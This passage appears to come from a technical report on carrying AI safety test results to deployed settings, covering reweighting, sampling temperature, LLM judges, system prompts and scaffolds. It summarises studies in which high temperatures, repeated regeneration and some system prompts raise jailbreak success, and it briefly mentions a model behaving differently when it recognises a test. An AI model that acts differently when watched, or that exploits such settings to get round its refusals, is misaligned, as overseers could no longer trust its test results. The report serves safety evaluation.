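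| Type of request | Share in test | Share in target | Failure rate, tested configuration | Failure rate, changed configuration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 33.3% | 98% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Borderline | 33.3% | 1.8% | 2% | 12% |
| Dangerous | 33.3% | 0.2% | 10% | 60% |
| Average over the test's mix | | | 4.03% | 24.03% |
| Average over the target's mix | | | 0.154% | 0.434% |

The testers report a failure rate of 4.03%. Reweighted to the target setting's mix, the rate is 0.98 × 0.1% + 0.018 × 2% + 0.002 × 10% = 0.154%. If the target setting uses the tested configuration, 0.154% is the correct rate for it, and the reported rate is about 26 times as high.

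If the target setting uses the changed configuration, the true failure rate is 0.434%, nearly three times the reweighted figure. In a million requests, that is 4,340 failures instead of the predicted 1,540. Reweighting the old test could produce 0.434% only by luck. Some set of weights would give that figure, since it lies between the lowest and highest of the old rates, but the old data can't be used to identify those weights. The selection diagram now has a mark on the response itself.

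Reweighting can generally correct for a changed mix of requests if the test covered the types that occur in the target setting. If the model's response to a given request changes, the correction requires new data or a defensible assumption. The same distinction applies when market researchers use language models to simulate consumers. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) gives the example of a company forecasting demand for a household product. Reweighting corrects the forecast if the simulated panel contains too many young city-dwellers, but no choice of weights removes the error if the model overstates how much young city-dwellers want the product.

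Testers can collect the new data without repeating the whole test. In the invented example, 100 dangerous requests sent to the changed configuration would produce about 60 failures instead of 10, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The testers could then put the new rates into the same formula.

A defended assumption can also justify carrying a result to another setting, though sometimes it gives only a limit instead of an estimate. Pearl and Bareinboim call their results a worst-case analysis because they allow every variable to alter the effect of every other, and they note that further assumptions would allow more results to be transferred. Suppose a company adds an external filter that can only block replies. If blocking a reply never creates a failure, and users send the same requests as before, the failure rate without the filter is an upper limit for the rate with it. The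 company would have to defend the assumption about users against the objection that they will rephrase blocked requests until one gets through.

### Overlap between the test and the target

Reweighting cannot supply a failure rate for a type of request that the test never included. Webster-Clark, Breskin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Transporting* that every combination of relevant characteristics found in the target population must also occur in the study, though the study may contain combinations that the target lacks. Epidemiologists call this requirement positivity, or overlap. A refusal benchmark can therefore include attacks that no customer of a small business would attempt. But a benchmark made up entirely of harmful requests cannot measure failures on ordinary requests, which may be 98% of the traffic.

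*Transportability Analyses in Comparative Effectiveness Research* (Adamson, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sets out a framework, endorsed by the International Society for Pharmacoepidemiology, that requires overlap between the two settings only in characteristics that change the size of the treatment's effect. For a safety test, these characteristics probably include the language of a request but not the time of day.

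*Safety That Does Not Transfer* (2026) examines medical advice in Hausa, a West African language. A frontier model gave advice consistent with national guidelines on every form of question, but the kind of models that clinics with few resources can run did not. The study was small, with 128 responses on three medical conditions. Its sample size does not affect its argument that a safety claim is "not false so much as inapplicable" when testers never try the language or the level of compression in use.

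The lack of Hausa requests is a failure of overlap, which testers can fix by adding Hausa requests to the test. But compression changes how the model responds, so testers also have to run the compressed copy.

Even when the test and target settings overlap, the test may include too few requests of some types to give a useful estimate. Suppose the testers in the worked example had sent 100 requests of each type. With a true failure rate of 0.1% on ordinary requests, they would most likely have seen no failures among those 100, and could have concluded with 95% confidence only that the rate was below about 3%. Since ordinary requests carry 98% of the weight, the reweighted failure rate could then be close to 3%, about twenty times the correct 0.154%. A test that concentrates on dangerous requests measures the failure rate on those requests well, but may leave the overall rate in the target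 setting almost unknown.

Reweighting also requires records that describe both settings in the same terms. Webster-Clark and colleagues demonstrate the method with a chemotherapy trial of 3,871 women, most of whom joined in the 2000s, and a target population of 46,739 women diagnosed with breast cancer between 2018 and 2022. HER2 status, which affects treatment, was unknown for 53% of the women in the trial and 10% of those in the target population, so the researchers had to merge "negative" with "unknown". The two groups also differed so much in age and HER2 status that the weights could not fully balance the other characteristics. A company that sorts its traffic into twelve topics would have a similar problem before it could reweight results from a benchmark that uses seven different topics.

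### Is a configuration a treatment or a population?

The trial in the Los Angeles example had a treatment and a population, and a model's configuration could correspond to either. A new system prompt could count as a new treatment for the same requests. Or the model's safety training could be the treatment, and the laptops running four-bit copies could be a second population in which the training may work differently.

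A footnote in Pearl and Bareinboim's paper discusses work by the epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and Tyler VanderWeele on treatments that come in several versions, such as "exercise at least 15 minutes a day", which could mean walking or swimming. Predicting the effect of one version from an experiment with another is a special case of transportability. On this view, the tested configuration and the customer's configuration are two versions of a treatment. Webster-Clark and colleagues list identical treatment in both settings as a condition for transport. A changed configuration violates this condition, so the old result does not carry over without a further assumption.

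(The same condition requires that taking part in a study does not itself alter the outcome, as *Counterfactual prediction from machine learning models* spells out. A model that behaves differently when it recognises a test would break that part.)

The other footnote limits the paper to "nature-induced, not man-made disparities". This does not exclude differences in configuration, even though people choose them. The footnote excludes differences that arise from study design, as when researchers draw two samples from one population by different criteria. A benchmark that picks out harmful requests from a larger pool creates such a disparity, which statisticians treat as selection bias, using related methods. A four-bit copy computes its replies differently however the testers draw their sample. The diagram represents this difference as a mark on the response, whether or not a person caused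 it.

If we treat the configuration as part of the population, the test and target populations differ in something that directly affects the response, and no information about the requests can remove that effect. Testers also cannot reweight by configuration when they tested only one. *Transporting results in an observational epidemiology setting* points out that the characteristics researchers adjust for cannot include whatever separates the two populations, such as place or period. Here, every test response came from one configuration and every target response will come from another, so there are no shared cases to weight.

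Under both views, therefore, a changed configuration needs new data or a defended assumption. The exception is when testers have run several configurations and know how common each one is in the target setting. They can then average over configurations just as they average over types of request.

### Who has used the theory for AI

The theory has had few applications to language models so far. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) applies it to steering vectors, adjustments to a model's internal activity that push its behaviour in some direction. A vector that makes a model more honest on one set of prompts may not do so on other prompts, in other models or after release. According to the paper, researchers who study models' inner workings have mostly not adopted the tools for deciding when a vector's effect will carry over.

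In *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) use transportability to set out what an institution must show before it applies the result of a successful trial of an AI system to a new setting. They propose that the institution state, in a document called a validity case, how the new setting differs and which causal relationships stay the same.

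Mukundan and colleagues also raise a problem for the reweighting formula. In an open-ended conversation, users' messages depend partly on the model's previous replies, so past conversations alone cannot establish what future users will send. The type of request is then less like age in the Los Angeles examples and more like the biomarker, because the configuration affects it. For example, a configuration that refuses more often will receive more rephrased requests. A company that weights the new configuration's failure rates by traffic recorded under the old one is therefore using the wrong shares of each request type. Only comparing forecasts with later results can show how much this matters.

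The most detailed application is by Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*. They studied the quality of responses, not their safety, and asked when a cheap LLM judge can replace an expensive one. They took 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous models, and generated responses in five configurations:

- Llama 3.3 70B with a standard system prompt
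- the same model and prompt with a different random seed
- the same model with a modified system prompt
- the larger Llama 3.1 405B
- a configuration designed to give confusing, low-quality answers

The cheap judge, GPT-4.1 nano, scored every response. GPT-5's scores counted as correct, but GPT-5 cost about sixteen times as much. Landesberg and Narayan used a sample of responses from the first configuration to work out how to convert GPT-4.1 nano's scores into GPT-5's. They then audited the conversion in each of the other configurations by checking whether the average difference between GPT-5's scores and the converted scores was zero.

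The conversion passed for the new seed, the modified system prompt and the larger model. It failed for the unhelpful configuration, whose responses it overrated by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. The prompts were identical in all five configurations, so checking for changes in the prompts would not have revealed the failure. Landesberg and Narayan distinguish distribution shift, in which the prompts change, from transport failure, in which the configuration produces a different kind of response and the judge's bias changes with it. Despite the error, the conversion correctly ranked the unhelpful configuration last.

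They also tried to avoid generating new responses by reusing stored ones from the first configuration, giving more weight to those that another configuration would have been more likely to produce. The best version of this method put pairs of configurations in the right order 47% of the time, slightly worse than chance, compared with 94% when they used fresh responses from each configuration. One reason was that the first configuration seldom wrote responses typical of the others. Only 19% of its stored responses fell in the range typical of the larger model. The estimates of each response's likelihood were also unreliable. This is good evidence that stored responses cannot replace fresh ones from a new configuration, at least when responses are long and free-form.

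The audit of the modified system prompt shows that the cheap judge's scores still meant the same thing on average, not that system prompts leave behaviour unchanged. Errors in different groups of requests can also cancel out in that average. The paper recommends auditing 50 to 200 responses per configuration, and a safety audit of that size would have to sample dangerous requests separately.

A correction for a judge's errors carries over to another setting only if the quantities it relies on stay the same. Suppose a judge flags 90% of unsafe responses and 2% of safe ones. In a test where half of the responses are unsafe, 98% of its flags are correct, but in a product where 0.2% are unsafe, only 8% are. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) therefore recommends carrying over the judge's two error rates, which should stay the same as long as the judge and its instructions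 do, rather than the share of flags that are correct.

Landesberg and Narayan compared their own method with a correction based on error rates, changing the share of good responses in the calibration sample. The error-rate correction stayed within 0.007 of the truth on average, while their method was off by as much as 0.14. Their method was more precise when the calibration sample had the same share of good responses as the data being evaluated. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) combines reweighting with a model's predictions of human ratings to correct for differences in both the system's outputs and the people who rate them.

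### The missing diagram of a language model

One objection is that nobody knows the causal diagram of a language model. Researchers can explain only fragments of what a modern model's weights do, so if the theory needs a diagram of that mechanism, it seems impossible to apply.

The causal diagram for a safety test can be very coarse. Arrows run from the request and the configuration to the response, and from the response and the judge's instructions to the label. We know these arrows because people built the software that way. Applying the theory does not require knowing the function that turns a request into a response. When testers set the configuration and choose the requests themselves, no hidden factor can affect both the configuration and the response. Epidemiologists, by contrast, must worry about hidden factors that affect both the treatment and the outcome.

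The objection does succeed against a more ambitious use of the theory, which is to carry a result from one configuration to another without new data. This requires someone to justify leaving out the mark on the response. To do that, they must know which changes to a prompt, a temperature or a set of weights don't affect the model's behaviour, and we mostly don't know this. Pearl and Bareinboim concede that their method assumes an analyst who knows, at least qualitatively, where two populations may differ. Bareinboim and Pearl add that algorithms might help to infer a diagram from data where such knowledge is missing. For language models, the corresponding data would come from experiments that change one part of the configuration at a time and record which failure rates change.

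## Sampling settings chosen by the user

Temperature is a good setting to start such experiments with, because a short formula written by programmers turns a model's scores into a chosen word.

### From scores to words

The model's weights produce a score for every possible next word (strictly, every token). If word i has score sᵢ and the temperature is T, the word's probability is:

P(i) = exp(sᵢ/T) / Σ exp(sⱼ/T)

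The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A small T stretches the differences between scores, so the top word gets almost all of the probability, while a large T brings the probabilities closer together. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so software instead picks the highest-scoring word, a method called greedy decoding.

Suppose a harmful request leaves a model with only two possible first words, one that opens a refusal, with a score of 3, and one that opens a compliant answer, with a score of 0. The chance of complying is then 1/(1 + exp(3/T)):

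| Temperature | Chance of the refusing word | Chance of the complying word | Chance of complying at least once in ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 99.8% | 0.2% | 2% |
| 1 | 95.3% | 4.7% | 38% |
| 1.5 | 88.1% | 11.9% | 72% |

The example is fairly realistic. Refusals tend to begin with a few stock phrases, and *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that safety training mainly shapes the first few tokens of a response.

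Top-k and top-p remove unlikely words before the next word is sampled. With top-p at 0.95 and a temperature of 1, the refusing word alone exceeds the 95% threshold, so the complying word's chance falls from 4.7% to zero. At a temperature of 1.5, the refusing word falls below 95%, and the complying word keeps its 11.9% chance. (This assumes the software applies the temperature first, as it commonly does.) The effect of one setting can therefore depend on another. A newer rule, min-p, removes every word whose probability is below a chosen fraction of the top word's. Howard and colleagues note that such rules keep text coherent at temperatures that used to produce nonsense, so people can now use those temperatures for tasks like writing fiction.

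A higher temperature can also make compliance less likely. If the scores in the example were swapped, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 would lower the chance of complying from 95.3% to 88.1%.

### Repeated tries

The last column of the table comes from the formula for n independent tries, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance that a request gets an unsafe response on one try.

The p in the formula is the failure probability of a single request, so a benchmark's average failure rate cannot replace it. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, sent 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety benchmark, to the open model Qwen 2.5 7B. About 7.5% of responses failed. If every prompt had carried that risk, about 32% of prompts would have failed at least once in five tries, and practically all of them in 150. The real figures were 13.5%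 (771 prompts) and 27.3% (1,554 prompts), so most prompts never failed, even in 150 tries.

The average barely changed, from 7.50% with five tries per prompt to 7.54% with 150. Repeating prompts mostly helped the researchers identify which ones can fail, but it also gives the judge more chances to make mistakes. A judge that wrongly flags 0.5% of safe responses has a more than 50% chance of flagging at least one of 150 safe responses to the same prompt.

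### What happens when researchers change the temperature

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) tested four open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B) on 876 harmful prompts from the HarmBench and AdvBench datasets. Each model responded to each prompt five times at each of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1), with top-p and top-k switched off. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled every response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Averaged over the models, 7.8% of prompts received more than one label across their five responses at temperature 0, compared with 19.4% at temperature 1.

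Greedy decoding should give the same response every time, but some prompts still flipped at temperature 0. One likely cause is rounding error in the graphics chips, which can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks. Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical texts for only 17.6% of prompts. Another likely cause is the judge, which ran at its default temperature of 1 and sometimes labelled identical texts differently. Using three labels also raises the count. Across all 20 responses, 24.9% of prompts flipped, but this fell to 17.8% when Larsen counted partial compliance as full compliance, and to 11.4% when it counted as refusal.

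For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen also compared single responses with the majority label of all 20. A single response misclassified about 7.5% of prompts. With the temperature held fixed and five responses per prompt, the error was 1.3% at temperature 0 and 9.7% at temperature 1. The majority label is an odd standard for safety because it counts a prompt as refused even if the model fully complies six times in 20. A tester who sees one of those six responses is then counted as having made an error.

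More flipping did not mean more compliance overall. The rate of full compliance was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0%, which Larsen thinks may reflect less coherent text. Other studies give a mixed picture of how temperature affects the average failure rate:

- Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, retrained two small models on harmless data and sent them 440 unsafe requests. Going from temperature 0 to 0.7 raised the average failure rate of the Llama versions, though the ranges overlapped, and had no discernible effect on the Mistral versions.
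- Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, found nearly flat rates between 0 and 0.8 for three of four models. In a separate run with one of those three, Gemma 3n E4B, the rate rose from about 5.5% at temperature 0 to about 7.6% at 1.
- *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?* (2025) found that temperature changed how often two models wrote insecure programs, but that vaguer prompts led to less secure code at every temperature tested.

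Temperature may affect a model's safety more on adversarial prompts than on plain ones. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reports that failures on WildJailbreak, a set of adversarial prompts, rose sharply above a temperature of 0.8 in both models tested, while top-p and top-k had milder effects.

An experiment by Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, helps explain how responses can become less consistent while the average hardly changes. They sent 100 harmful prompts to two Llama 2 models under 49 combinations of sampling settings, and collected 49 responses to each prompt under each combination. The failure rate for a single response stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. But the share of prompts with at least one failure in 49 responses rose with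 temperature. At higher temperatures, many prompts became less likely to produce a failure, while others went from almost no chance of producing one to a small chance.

The two-word model shows how this can happen. Suppose refusing scores 3 and complying scores 0 for one request, and the scores are reversed for another. The average chance of complying is 50% at any temperature above zero, but the average chance of complying at least once in ten tries rises from 51% at a temperature of 0.5 to 86% at 1.5. So when the average stays flat across temperatures, the average risk is unchanged for a user who reads one response, but it can still change for a user who keeps pressing "regenerate".

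The evidence for a real loss of protection is stronger at temperatures above 1. Howard and colleagues took the prompts that seven open models refused under greedy decoding and sampled new responses at a temperature of 2. On average, 91.9% of the refusals persisted. Depending on the model, 14.5% to 38.2% of the refused prompts produced a coherent non-refusal at least once in ten tries. Some of these responses were harmless, because about half of the 2,650 prompts were requests a model should answer.

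### Models that looked alike on a shallow test

Broadwater mainly asked whether repeating prompts changes how models compare. He gave about 90 prompts in 18 risk categories to GPT-4o, GPT-OSS 20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B. The shallow test used three responses per prompt at temperature 0, and all four models scored between about 0.77 and 0.99 out of 1. The deep test used 100 responses per prompt at the same temperature, and models with similar shallow scores had quite different failure rates.

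Repetition probably deserves only part of the credit. The shallow test used a three-level score, and the deep test counted every response that was not both safe and coherent as a failure. A difference as large as the one between Gemma and GPT-OSS in the bottom row of this table should usually be visible in the shallow test's 270 or so responses, if the testers count failures in the same way:

| Responses counted as failures at temperature 0 | Gemma 3n E4B | GPT-OSS 20B |
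|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 5.4% | 1.3% |
| Harmful, or otherwise not a refusal | 19.5% | 1.7% |
| Harmful, not a refusal, or incoherent | 19.5% | 7.8% |

Gemma's failure rate is between 2.5 and 11 times that of GPT-OSS, depending on how failure is defined. GPT-OSS was the only model whose failure rate changed noticeably with temperature. With incoherent responses counted as failures, its rate fell from about 8% at temperature 0 to about 3% at 0.8. Most of that fall must have come from fewer incoherent responses, since harmful responses and other non-refusals made up only 1.7% of all responses at temperature 0.

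Even with these objections, a prompt that produces no failures in three tries cannot be assumed safe. For all four models, the share of prompts with no failures was lower after the deep test, as the formula for repeated tries predicts.

### Carrying a result from one temperature to another

Under the theory of transportability, applying test results to a changed configuration normally requires new data or a justified assumption. Temperature is a partial exception, because a known formula describes how changing it affects the model's output probabilities. The derivation below is this report's own, but it uses importance sampling, a standard statistical method.

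Suppose testers run a model at temperature 1 and store, at each step of each response, the probabilities of all the words the model could have chosen. They can work out what any of those probabilities would have been at temperature T:

p_T(w) = p₁(w)^(1/T) / Σ p₁(v)^(1/T)

The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its words, so the testers weight each stored response by the product of p_T(w)/p₁(w) over its words. To estimate the failure rate at temperature T, they add up the weights of the unsafe responses and divide by the total number of responses.

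In the two-word example, 1,000 tries at temperature 1 would give about 953 refusals and 47 compliant answers. To estimate the compliance rate at temperature 1.5 without running the model there, testers weight each compliant answer by 0.119/0.047, or about 2.5. The estimate is 47 × 2.5 / 1,000, or about 11.8%, close to the true 11.9%.

The method fails for long responses because each response's weight is the product of the ratios for all its words. Suppose the ratio at each word is equally likely to be 0.8 or 1.2. The average weight is then 1 at any length, but the average squared weight is 1.04ⁿ for a response of n words. Dividing the number of stored responses by that figure gives roughly the number of fresh responses they are worth. A thousand stored responses are worth about 676 fresh ones if each is 10 words long, 20 if each is 100 words long, and less than one at 300 words, the length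 at which Klerings and colleagues cut their responses off. At 300 words a typical weight is about 0.002, so the estimate depends on a few very rare responses that the testers have probably never seen. Landesberg and Narayan had the same problem when they reused responses across models and system prompts.

If a response's opening words largely determine whether it is a refusal, testers can use a simpler method and reweight only the opening. This follows Pearl and Bareinboim's biomarker example, with the opening as the biomarker. Suppose that, at either temperature, refusing openings never lead to failures and 60% of complying openings do. If 4.7% of openings comply at a temperature of 1 and 11.9% at 1.5, the failure rates are 0.6 × 4.7% = 2.8% and 0.6 × 11.9% = 7.1%. Testers could check the assumption with a modest number of fresh responses. It will probably fail at very high temperatures,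 where a compliant opening may lead into nonsense.

Results from a test at temperature 0 cannot be reweighted to estimate behavior at other temperatures. In the two-word example, the test produces only refusals, however often the testers repeat it, so it has no overlap with a setting in which compliant answers occur. Refusing scores of 3 and 0.1 would give identical results at temperature 0, but at a temperature of 1.5 the chance of complying would be 11.9% in the first case and 48.3% in the second. Testers could see the difference in stored scores for the first word, but a judge would have no compliant responses to label.

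Top-p and top-k settings stop a model from choosing its less likely words. Testers can reweight responses sampled without these limits to estimate how the model would behave with them, because those responses include the ones it would give under the limits. They can't do the reverse, because responses sampled under the limits leave out the excluded words.

### Who can still choose

Some hosted services have stopped offering these settings. In 2025, Anthropic told developers moving to Claude Sonnet 4.5 to set temperature or top-p, but not both. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), requests that change temperature, top-p or top-k from the default now return an error on Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, and can return one on Claude Haiku 5.5. In August 2026, the company removed the three parameters from the main methods of its Python library. Claude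 Sonnet 4.6 still accepts all three.

OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem before responding, generally accept no sampling settings either, according to a table in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on the company's developer forum. GPT-5.2 accepts temperature and top-p when its reasoning effort is set to "none". Developers control reasoning effort, and OpenAI's guide to GPT-6 Astra explains how to change it mid-conversation. A test covers only the effort level at which it was run, and there is no known formula for converting its results to other levels.

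Intermediary services may not apply the settings a user chooses. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* states that the service accepts a limit on reasoning tokens for Claude Sonnet 5 but ignores it. Testers who use such a service need to check that their settings took effect.

When a provider locks the sampling settings, tests run through the API use the same settings as every customer, so this source of mismatch disappears until the provider changes them. However, testers cannot run a locked model at temperature 0 to compare it with older results. Benchmarks already lacked a common setting, and Fraser and colleagues found published ones that used temperatures of 0.01, 0.7 and 1.0.

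Developers cannot lock the sampling settings on a local copy of a model. Someone running the model can set the temperature to 2 even if the developer recommends 0.6.

### Should testers cover every setting a user can choose?

The case for testing models at the settings users can choose is that whoever offers a setting should know what it does, and a result at one setting often does not determine the result at another. Howard and colleagues cite earlier work in which changing only the sampling settings weakened the safeguards of open models.

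Temperature is continuous, so nobody can test every value, but the probabilities in the formula change smoothly with temperature, and a few well-spaced values should show the shape of the curve. Top-p and min-p need more care because a word can drop out suddenly, as the complying word did in the example.

Cost is a weaker objection than it first appears. Five temperatures, four values of top-p and four of top-k make 80 combinations. Testing each combination on 400 requests, with ten responses per request, takes 320,000 responses. Broadwater's experiments used about 1,400 input tokens and 400 output tokens per response, including those used by the judge. At the prices in Anthropic's release notes for Claude Opus 5.5 ($4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens), the whole grid would cost about $4,350. This is a small expense for a large company, but a significant one for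 a university group comparing twenty models. Crossing the grid with ten system prompts and three levels of compression would raise the cost to about $130,000 per model, and tasks in which a model works for hours use far more tokens per response.

Testers can also vary the number of responses they sample by temperature or by prompt. Larsen recommends one response per prompt at temperature 0, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones. Broadwater and Broadwater sampled five responses to every prompt, then used a statistical model to rank the prompts with no failures by how likely they were to fail later. The top tenth of that ranking contained 25.4% of the prompts that failed in the longer run for Qwen 2.5 7B and 18.7% for Gemma 3n E4B, compared with the 10% expected from a random choice. The method is a decent way to find failures, but it selects prompts that are riskier than average,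 so their failure rate can't be applied directly to the other prompts.

A provider could instead make refusals depend less on temperature. Howard and colleagues propose a method in which the software first decodes greedily and checks whether the response begins like a refusal. If it does, the user gets the greedy refusal. If not, the software discards those words and samples at the user's temperature. At a temperature of 2, the method preserved 98.3% of refusals, compared with 91.9% without it. It lengthened the typical wait for other responses by 2.2% to 4.3%. With such a check, a refusal rate measured at temperature 0 would nearly hold at every temperature. Someone with a local copy can leave the check out, so the developer of an open model would still have to test high temperatures without it.

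## System prompts and the software around the model

Testers can only learn a system prompt's effect by running the model with it. The temperature formula converts failure rates between temperatures for short responses, but no formula converts a failure rate under one system prompt into the rate under another.

The model's developer, companies that build on the API, users and people with local copies can all write system prompts or add to them. A company might use its prompt to make the model a bank's customer assistant. Some chat products also store facts from a user's past conversations and insert them into the prompt, so two users of the same product can have different system prompts. A scaffold may supply a different system prompt for each call it makes to the model.

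A test with no system prompt covers only customers who leave the prompt empty, and a test with the developer's own prompt covers one product, so neither shows how the model behaves in, for example, a bank's assistant that has its own prompt.

### Two reasons for a higher refusal rate

A new system prompt may raise a model's refusal rate on harmful requests because the model distinguishes them better from harmless ones, or because it refuses more requests of every kind. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions such as picking a suspect out of a line-up, separates the two explanations using the refusal rate on harmful requests (H) and the refusal rate on harmless ones (F).

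The theory assumes that each request has some degree of apparent danger, and that the model refuses when this exceeds a threshold. Unsafe requests look more dangerous on average, but the two kinds overlap. Each kind follows a bell curve, and the curves have the same width. Discriminability, d′, is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them, and a lower c means a greater willingness to refuse. The formulas are:

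d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Suppose a model starts with the rates in the first row of this table:

| | H (unsafe requests refused) | F (safe requests refused) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original system prompt | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 |
| Lower threshold, same discriminability | 93% | 31% | 2 | −0.5 |
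| Better discriminability | 93% | 7% | 3 | 0 |

A benchmark of only harmful requests would show the same improvement in the second and third rows, from 84% to 93%. But the model refuses nearly a third of harmless requests with the lower threshold, and only about one in fifteen with better discriminability.

### Seventy-two system prompts on thirteen models

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, applied this theory to 13 models. They wrote 72 system prompts in eight families, each with its own priority:

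- answering directly
- refusing harmful requests
- asking for clarification
- relying on evidence
- obeying higher-ranking instructions
- ignoring instructions inside quoted text
- offering safe alternatives
- treating harmful text as material to analyse

Each family of prompts had three levels of clarity. One vague prompt in the refusal family was "Be safety-first when responding." Explicit prompts described the requests to refuse, and third-level prompts added instructions for doubtful cases.

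Ten open models received 600 unsafe and 250 safe requests under every prompt. The safe requests came from XSTest, which includes harmless requests that contain alarming words. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, labelled the responses without seeing the requests.

The average criterion was 0.553 with prompts that favoured answering and 0.302 with prompts that favoured refusing, and it was lower with the refusing prompts in all 13 models. For a model with a d′ of 2.4, lowering the criterion from 0.553 to 0.302 would raise H from 74% to 82% and F from 4.0% to 6.7%. Discriminability changed less. The largest difference between prompt families that Gupta and Tanwisuth report was a d′ of 2.46 for answering and 2.25 for evidence, and the direction of this difference varied between models.

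Models were also more willing to refuse when prompts were clearer, with the average criterion falling from 0.506 to 0.435 to 0.363 over the three levels. Discriminability hardly changed (2.36, 2.35 and 2.41). At the third level, however, many prompts outside the refusal family also told the model to refuse clearly harmful requests, and that instruction alone, rather than clarity, could explain the change.

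Discriminability (d′) depended far more on the choice of model than on the choice of prompt. Among the ten open models, d′ ranged from 0.98 to 3.02. A model with a d′ of 1 would have to refuse 69% of safe requests to refuse 93% of unsafe ones. A system prompt that only moves the refusal threshold can't make the model better at telling the two apart.

The evidence is weaker for the three frontier models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, because they received only 28 to 30 of the XSTest requests. Eight of the 28 requests given to every model were unsafe, so a single response could change H by 12.5 percentage points. The main pattern held when Gupta and Tanwisuth left these models out.

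The labels have problems too. One person checked 105 responses from the frontier models. The judge's labels matched on 18 of the 21 responses the person called refusals, but on only five of the 27 the person called safe help. The analysis also counts clarifying questions as non-refusals, so prompts that favour clarification can lower d′ without producing more harmful answers.

If d′ stays the same across prompts, testers could use it to carry a result from one prompt to another. Suppose a published test gives a d′ of 2, and a company finds that the model refuses 31% of safe but sensitive requests under the company's own prompt. The formula then predicts that the model refuses 93% of unsafe requests under that prompt, although the company hasn't sent any. That d′ stays the same is a licensing assumption in Pearl and Bareinboim's sense, and the study gives it some support.

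The prediction is rough, though. At an F of 5%, a d′ of 2.25 implies an H of 73%, while a d′ of 2.46 implies 79%. It also depends on the requests being similar, because d′ is lower when unsafe requests are harder to recognise. None of the 72 prompts told a model to abandon its safety rules, so the study gives no reason to expect d′ to stay stable under an "uncensored" prompt.

### Which changes to a prompt matter?

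System prompts like those in ordinary products can have much larger effects on a small model. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, tested Gemma 3 4B with 100 system prompts. A language model wrote the prompts to resemble real deployments, in six categories that included safety guidelines, personas, output formats and specialist subjects. With each prompt, the model received the same 2,622 requests, nearly all of them adversarial. Depending on the prompt, between 22.1% and 79.6% of the requests counted as successful attacks.

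With that many requests, chance could move each figure by only about two points. If discriminability stayed constant, the criterion would have to differ by about 1.6 between the two extremes, more than six times the average difference between the answering and refusing prompts. The extremes of 100 prompts would lie further apart than two averages anyway, but this gap is still very large.

Some of the gap may come from how responses were scored. Helm and colleagues counted a response as a successful attack if it had at least ten characters and contained none of 30 standard refusal phrases. A model playing a pirate might refuse in words that are not on the list, and its refusal could then be counted as a successful attack. Across 79 different models, this keyword method gave a similar ranking to an LLM judge but higher attack success rates. The range also doesn't show which kinds of prompt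 produced the extremes.

Changing the prompt had little effect in another experiment. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether stored facts about a user distort a model's answers, for example by leading it to endorse the user's beliefs. It ran five models with general instructions in the style of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, using 50 cases for each type of failure. A case counted as a failure if at least one of three responses failed. GPT-5.2 endorsed users' beliefs in 58% of cases under each of the three prompts, and the other models' rates rose or fell with no consistent pattern.

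These results are not evidence that the three prompts are interchangeable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used irrelevant memories in 38% of cases under two prompts and 50% under the Claude-style one, a difference of six cases that could easily be chance. Three of the models endorsed users' beliefs in all or nearly all cases, so a worse prompt could hardly have raised their rates.

Other parts of the prompt mattered much more. When Pulipaka and colleagues replaced each user's stored facts with another user's, the rates at which models endorsed users' beliefs fell from 59–100% to 6–42%. Some fall was likely because the researchers had searched for combinations of facts and questions that cause failures. They also tried instructions about how to use memories. The best instructions helped GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but Llama 4 Maverick, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro still endorsed users' beliefs at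 high rates.

The three studies measured different behaviours, so they don't contradict one another. Together they suggest that a prompt change matters most when the new text concerns the behaviour being tested. Swapping one set of general instructions for another may have little effect on how a model uses memories, whereas adding a rule about refusals changes how often it refuses. Testers can use this to decide which prompts to try first, but the results for Gemma 3 4B suggest that an innocuous-looking prompt isn't always harmless.

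### Three scaffolds compared with a direct call

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested the software around the model. The experiment used four benchmarks and six models: GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick, Claude Opus 4.6, Mistral Large 2, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. "Safe" has a different meaning in each benchmark:

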